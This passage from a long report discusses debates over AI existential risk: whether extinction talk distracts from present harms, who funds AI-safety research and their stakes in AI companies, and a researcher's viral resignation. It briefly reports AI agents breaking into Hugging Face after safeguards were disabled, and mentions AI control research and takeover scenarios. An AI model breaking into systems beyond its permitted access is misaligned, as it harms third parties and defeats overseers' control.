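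Later that year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the fullest version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and people copy one another in deciding what to focus on. They compared rogue AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger that humanity spends little on because other problems are more pressing. They supported some research on existential risk and objected only to making it a global priority. They also claimed that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true."

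Critics repeated the charge in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called such talk a "highly convenient way" to avoid known harms, and noted that it came just as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) considered many of those giving warnings sincere, but wanted urgent laws on fraud, deepfakes, artists' copyright and AI-generated child abuse images.

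Ball also thinks that stories about rogue machines misdirect blame. Press reports said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Both descriptions can be true, since OpenAI made the break-in possible but nobody had told the agents to do it.

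Even if attention is limited, talk of extinction need not distract from present harms. It might take time from tax policy or football instead of algorithmic bias, and it might interest people who had never thought about AI. Swoboda and colleagues broke the popular argument into claims that extinction talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. For each claim, they asked whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it comes at the expense of addressing present harms. They judged the argument "largely unsupported". The success of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation of the investment boom. Extinction talk could still distract parliaments, though, even if it doesn't distract the public.

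### The public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

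Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
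|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically clear, and it counts against the critics' claim. The fall of 0.42 is the only hint of distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

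The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because people can rate every concern highly. Extinction stories had also been in the news for a year by 2024, so the experiments measured only the added effect of five more stories.

Hoes and Gilardi also chose what every participant read, whereas an editor with one space on the front page has to choose between superintelligence and a faulty welfare algorithm. Readers may never learn about the story left out. A parliamentary committee has to make the same kind of choice about its timetable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

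### Researchers

The figure that only 3 per cent of AI researchers worry most about extinction comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), a survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, offered no payment, and had a response rate of 7.6 per cent. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, 3,718 replied in their own words to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted each reply by hand into up to three categories.

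| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The worries varied so much that even the most common made up barely a tenth of replies. Only 3 per cent of respondents worried most about extinction, but the shares were similarly small for bias (4.5 per cent) and concentrated power (3.9 per cent), two of the harms that talk of extinction is said to distract from.

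The result also depends on how the team drew the categories. They put "Eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, although Carlsmith would probably call that an existential catastrophe. They put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. Adding disempowerment, safety, alignment and control, and advanced AI to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent. But combining the worries about misuse and overuse makes a bigger difference, since nearly a quarter of replies mentioned some kind of either. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

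None of this contradicts the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median respondent put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent. A researcher can accept that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to a public debate dominated by extreme claims, and it is reasonable evidence of that, at least for mid-2024. But it counts against the idea that extinction talk has distracted researchers, because very few named extinction after more than a year of headlines about it. Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the survey, is also Ball's source for the claim that existential warnings may create a "smokescreen", but the survey suggests that these warnings have not misled most researchers.

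The survey also provides slight evidence that different worries about AI can rise together. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1), and also privacy (5 per cent against 2). These figures don't show what the researchers worked on or which projects received funding.

### Lawmakers

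AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* cites a change in official language as evidence of distraction. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI didn't list societal collapse among the risks, but by September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction.

The European Union legislated on present harms despite the talk of extinction. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, with obligations for "high-risk" uses of AI that include hiring, education, policing and border control. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the deadline for these uses to December 2027. The delay matters because these are the harms the critics care about most, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes it to technical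 standards that weren't ready. A critic may doubt this, but pressure from companies that dislike the rules would explain the delay even if fear of extinction played no part.

The same amendment adds protections against present harms. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* reports that from 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

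An American bill gives the critics better evidence. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's safety rules.

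The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, but not state laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office said this would cover a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Gebru and colleagues had asked for disclosure and watermarking in 2023, so the draft would add provisions on catastrophe while overriding some protections against present harm.

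Fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to have produced that bargain. Obernolte wanted a single federal framework that "promotes innovation", and the override would also replace state laws on the safety of the most advanced models. In this case, people who feared catastrophe were defending laws on present harms. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the override, partly because states do more for child safety and consumers.

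Lawmakers' time is scarce, and present harms can also take it away from catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who is negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks, cancelled a committee session before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Richards and colleagues that work on known harms never gets in the way of work on existential risk.

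Lawmakers sometimes address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day, one Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers for harm and another published a plan for catastrophic risks. Neither proposal is law, so it is too early to say whether one will displace the other.

### Shared remedies and real conflicts

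Present harms and the risk of extinction often call for the same measures. Outside audits and protection for whistleblowers could expose a biased hiring system or an AI that evades its overseers. Richards and colleagues agree that research on detecting manipulation by AI would help now, and that nobody should put autonomous AI in the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

Preventing extinction and reducing present harms do sometimes call for different measures. Stopping companies from releasing their models openly might keep dangerous systems out of reach, but Richards and colleagues warn that it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. In a milder example from Swoboda and colleagues, removing bias from training data may help today's users but do nothing to reduce the risk from a superintelligence. A government that has to choose between such measures needs to know how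 likely the catastrophe is.

Attention to a threat is a distraction only if the threat deserves less attention than it gets, so the distraction charge can't by itself show that the fear of extinction is overstated. Richards and colleagues therefore spend much of their essay arguing that extinction by AI is extremely unlikely. They say AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, and that automating the whole economy would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. Readers who are convinced by this already have a reason to put present harms first, but those who think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could reply that present harms are the distraction.

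In an editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks "and indeed their connections".

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws the closest connection between present harms and existential risk. In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes one abrupt catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

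Kasirzadeh imagines a catastrophe that happens without superintelligence. In 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals can break into homes and infrastructure through cheap connected devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust hinders any common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

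One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted all of it. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from Covid-19. In Bostrom's terms, a collapse from which the survivors rebuild is "endurable", however terrible. Kasirzadeh also makes a weaker claim, that accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential, which is much easier to defend.

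*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, even if they don't destroy civilisation themselves. For example, a country whose citizens trust no official source would probably handle an engineered pandemic badly.

If that is right, some of the money spent on fighting misinformation or surveillance also lowers existential risk, and the two camps have less to disagree about, though they would still have to share a budget. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger of a sudden takeover requires central control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulating harms require many separate regulators that watch their own sectors and share their findings. Kasirzadeh wants governments to do both, and recommends that safety researchers give gradual catastrophe as much attention as sudden catastrophe.

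## Who pays for existential-risk research and what stake they have in AI

The research on gradual catastrophe that Kasirzadeh recommends needs funding. Most of the money for work on existential risk from AI comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology, some of whom have also invested in AI companies. Those investments matter because governments and the public learn how dangerous the companies' systems are partly from organisations that these donors support.

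### The early donors

When the field was still tiny, the same people were funding warnings about AI and investing in it. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, which set out to build the kind of machine MIRI was worried about. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor.

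Elon Musk gave $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the fund has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants, most of them meant to reduce existential risk from AI.

The largest donors came to AI through charity evaluation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz also donated to OpenAI early on, but fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial.

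Two more donors came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the FTX exchange and was later convicted of fraud, started a large fund for longtermist projects, which collapsed with the exchange in November 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay about the field's conflicts of interest, estimates that the collapse removed about $32 million a year from AI safety. The field then depended even more on Moskovitz and Tuna.

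### The money in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, itself a small funder, keeps a list of who funds AI safety. The table shows its figures, many of them estimates, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
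| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
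| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 | The investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors on a public platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Donations |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient gave 72 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and is expected to give 54 per cent in 2026. Its giving is more than doubling, but other funders' giving is growing faster. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for 13 per cent of the 2026 total, although it hasn't yet published a list of its AI grants.

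The 54 per cent is only a rough guide, because the $1 billion is what Coefficient has allocated to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Its published AI and catastrophic-risk grants for 2026, together with three large AI grants missing from its database, come to about $527 million. If Coefficient gave no more than that, and everyone else gave what Manifund expects, its share would be 38 per cent. The 2025 figure has a similar problem, because $85 million of the $409 million came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Leaving that out lowers Coefficient's share for the year from 72 to 67 per cent.

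Other uncertainties could make Coefficient's share higher. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. If Longview only matched its 2025 giving, Coefficient's share would be 58 per cent.

Some of the other funders also pass on Moskovitz's money. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round. If Coefficient's billion includes none of this money, his and Tuna's share rises to about 56 per cent. Coefficient also gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, so BlueDot's grants overlap with Coefficient's.

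Coefficient is by far the largest source of funding by each way of counting, as it has admitted in a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders". But existential risk is only part of what it supports. According to Reid, it has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, as much as it has allocated to all catastrophic risks.

### Why published totals disagree

Critics of the funding often quote much larger sums. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI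 is manufactured.

Those four have plausibly provided more than $1 billion. A database that Manifund launched in August 2026 tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders since 2007.

A report from the Bull Moose Project, an American political group, gives a much higher figure. According to the New York Post's account of the report, quoted in the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a network of donors around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The same account puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at just over $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The blog calls the Post's presentation "deceptive even for them".

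The $37.8 billion figure is weaker still. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the same figure as an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders might give away if they keep a promise to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. The promise names no recipients, and the estimate rests on reported shareholdings. If the two figures have the same origin, the Bull Moose Project's count of the money in a campaign about AI includes donations that nobody has yet made and that may go to hospitals or universities.

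Passing money between organisations can also inflate funding totals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations for longtermist projects, closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. It is giving most of this to applicants through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Adding up what each organisation gives away will count those dollars at least twice.

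Mistakes can also make the totals too small. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is more useful for its account of who funds whom than for its totals. It says that Coefficient and its predecessor have directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, but later gives the same sum as everything Coefficient has distributed, for all causes, since 2011. Coefficient says it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 alone. The essay also calls the co-founders' $37.8 billion "roughly seven times" the $336 million, when it is about 112 times as much.

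### How the conflict of interest arises

A conflict of interest can exist without anyone behaving badly. In AI safety it could arise in four steps:

1. A donor who fears dangerous AI buys shares in a company that promises to build it more carefully.
2. The company succeeds, and the shares become a large part of what the donor can give away.
3. The donor pays for nonprofits that study AI risk, some of which evaluate the company.
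4. A damaging evaluation could lower the value of the shares, and so reduce the money available for the whole field.

Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first big investment round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he became an observer on its board. Moskovitz was also a board observer. In a New York Times article quoted at length in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing".

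Suppose a foundation has $4 billion, half of it in one AI company, and an evaluator's critical report cuts the company's share price by 10 per cent. The foundation loses $200 million. If it then trims every grant in proportion, an evaluator with a $10 million grant loses $500,000. The evaluator therefore has only a modest reason to soften its report, but the foundation has a much stronger reason to prefer evaluators who are unlikely to criticise the company. Nobody can tell from share registers whether funders do choose researchers in this way.

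A donor who owns part of Anthropic might also gain when an evaluator embarrasses OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. A harsh report on one company is therefore poor evidence that the evaluator is independent of that company's competitors.

SaferAI, which Campos founded, comes close to the full pattern. It scores AI companies on how well they manage risk, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as its main funder. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on technical projects, including the ratings method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. It also publishes its methods, so outsiders can check the ranking. The essay found no published conflict-of-interest policy.

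Personal ties add to the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has affected Coefficient's grants.

### Redwood Research and METR

The evaluators don't all have the same funders. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, relies heavily on Coefficient. Redwood's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its tax filing gives no reason for the drop, which may only reflect the end of a grant.

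Coefficient has since given Redwood much more. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the grant at $36 million, while Manifund lists more than $70 million over two years. The figures would agree if the $36 million covers a single year. Coefficient's funding alone now lets Redwood spend about twelve times as much each year as it did in 2024.

Redwood's funding matters because Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to scrutinise its agents after they broke into Hugging Face. Redwood could provide that scrutiny because a donor had paid for its staff. Stan warns that such scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The warning is fair, but it fits future funding better than past funding, because Redwood's existing grant came from a foundation built mainly on a Facebook fortune.

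METR, which no longer takes gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, has also tried to avoid depending on one donor. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but its current supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network of existential-risk funders.

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, calls METR financially dependent on the company's success through its donors' shareholdings, and objects to its acting as the independent evaluator that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. The public record doesn't establish that connection, and even if it did, donors' owning shares would not put METR "on Anthropic's payroll".

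METR's dependence on access is better documented. It tests some OpenAI and Anthropic systems before their release, but no law requires either company to allow this. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop cooperating without affecting METR's income. A law guaranteeing evaluators access to the systems would prevent this, but having more donors would not.

AI companies also pay for some safety research directly, and their stake in AI is easy to see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft back the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

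### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). The company was worth $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

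Before the listing, Lichtenberg wrote in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) that each co-founder held about 240 million shares and that their value could double when the company went public. At $14 billion each, 80 per cent of the co-founders' combined stakes is about $78 billion. If the seven gave 2 per cent of that sum to AI safety each year, they would add almost $1.6 billion a year, not much less than all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Nearly half of the field's money could then come from people who run one of the companies the field evaluates.

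The company plans to give too. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth about $87 billion at the first day's closing value. The board could give the fund another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits and won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so any AI safety group it funded would be taking Anthropic's money.

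Even larger sums are possible. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in charitable assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both listings go ahead. To reach that figure, donors would have to give away nearly 11 per cent of the $370 billion each year, about twice the 5 per cent that American law generally requires of private foundations. The projection covers all charity, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

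Owning a stake hasn't stopped Moskovitz from criticising Anthropic. On the day of the listing he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. Both are evidence that owning shares has not so far produced agreement with the company. They are weaker evidence about the future, since most of the new money has not yet reached any nonprofit.

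### Safeguards and remaining gaps

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. That addresses the suspicion that they fund alarm about AI to enrich themselves. But their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether it supports people who evaluate Anthropic. The Good Ventures tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* stop at 2024, before the transfer, so they don't show which nonprofit received the shares.

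In October 2026 Coefficient adopted a stronger safeguard for new investments in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or protection against disease. It sometimes makes such investments and expects to make several more. By default, it will immediately donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent".

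Giving the shares away weakens the link between a company's value and Coefficient's budget much more than a promise to ignore them would. A small link remains because Coefficient is also a major funder of the Against Malaria Foundation. In August 2026 it announced $212 million for the foundation's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares rose sharply in value, Coefficient could cut its own grants to the foundation and spend the savings elsewhere. It need not do so, since the foundation says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years.

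The policy applies only to future investments, so it doesn't cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in 2025. The 'by default' wording also allows exceptions. And Coefficient can't impose the policy on Tallinn, Anthropic's co-founders or the OpenAI Foundation, whose ability to give depends directly on OpenAI's value.

The Astralis Foundation goes further and takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that no single donor dominates its funds. If the foundation reaches its target of about $100 million for 2026, it will show that a safety funder can raise a substantial sum under strict rules, though that is only 5 per cent of the total Manifund expects. Manifund's description of the rule also doesn't mention outside investors, who may have more at stake in a company than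 most of its staff.

In medicine, journals and regulators commonly expect researchers to disclose when a drug company pays for a study of its own product. No comparable rule requires an AI evaluator to say which of its donors own shares in the companies it tests, or donors to tell the evaluator about those shares. Disclosure would let readers of a safety report see whether there was a conflict of interest, though it wouldn't remove the conflict.

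## Whether the alarm is promoted by those who gain from it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

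Many people still suspected that the alarm was a stunt. Some blamed the AI companies, whose products sound more powerful if they could end the world. Others blamed the donors who pay for AI safety work and want governments to act on it.

### How the warning spread

The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's resignation by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024. According to Stanciuc, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He also published a plan to continue building AI.

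Hubinger and Coxon agreed less closely than it sounded, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covered the next ten years, while Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, little more than four years away. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he worried that pressure to race would make the company cut corners later.

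Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate joined the same bill. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, with support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX.

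The idea of a slowdown predated Coxon's posts. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), dated four days before Coxon resigned, urged the leading companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon reached so many more people than better-known researchers who had said much the same. One answer is that the public was already annoyed with the industry. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. The other is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade,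 in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are not evidence for or against the danger.

### Whether somebody arranged it

Coxon had help with publicity. The newsletter Interconnects notes that he arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and its author suspects that he also asked safety groups to spread the word. It calls this "opportunistic media coordination" but considers Coxon sincere. Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) says that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews, although Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation.

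If that is true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and they have a reason to trust him less on other matters. It doesn't follow that he invented his fears, since campaigners for nearly every cause, including those who are right, hire publicists.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, thinks the fear of it is misguided. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but objects to the order of events. Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology" that has reportedly taken effective altruist money. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records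 no longer seem to be public.

The order matters because much of the coverage treated Coxon as an engineer who became afraid of AI because of what he saw at work. If he already feared AI before he worked on it, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw there, and he might have come to the same view at any other company. It is still some evidence, since three years inside the industry evidently didn't reassure him.

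### Danger as an advertisement

A company that says its product might kill everyone is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Gary Marcus thinks talk of doom has made the leading companies richer. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and that journalists have let the industry set the terms of the debate.

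If the warnings were only a sales technique, most staff at the companies issuing them would privately disbelieve them. The warnings would also make those companies look good, and people with nothing to sell would have little reason to issue similar ones.

The timing fits the sceptics' argument. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing in June, and both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned. Anthropic's listing in November raised a record sum, so the alarm didn't frighten investors away. But the companies could show buyers how intelligent their models were without suggesting that the models might kill them. On the day Coxon posted, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was telling reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and a model in training that would be much more powerful than its best public one.

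The staff's statements are harder to explain as advertising. Hubinger said that AI was dangerous and that his own employer had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, a statement unlikely to attract investors two months before a share sale. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns part of OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price.

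The Algorithmic Bridge lists other employees of both companies who voiced similar fears, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Jason Wolfe. Interconnects describes such people as a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely and has no model to sell, has put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

There is also a little evidence that the rhetoric has lost Anthropic goodwill. City AM's *Claude was the nice guy of AI* reports that a bank's technology chief was considering other suppliers, and that an executive at one of Anthropic's major investors complained of Anthropic's hypocrisy. This is weak evidence, because the anecdotes are anonymous and the bank's complaint was that Anthropic seemed to celebrate the loss of office jobs.

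The argument that AI companies deliberately spread fear as advertising therefore looks weak. Ball doesn't quite hold it, since he thinks the companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He sees the belief as sincere and convenient. It makes the people who hold it important, and it gives them a reason to keep going, because anyone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous and inevitable will want to build it before somebody less careful does. The Algorithmic Bridge describes a series of companies founded on this reasoning, each to stop the previous one from winning.

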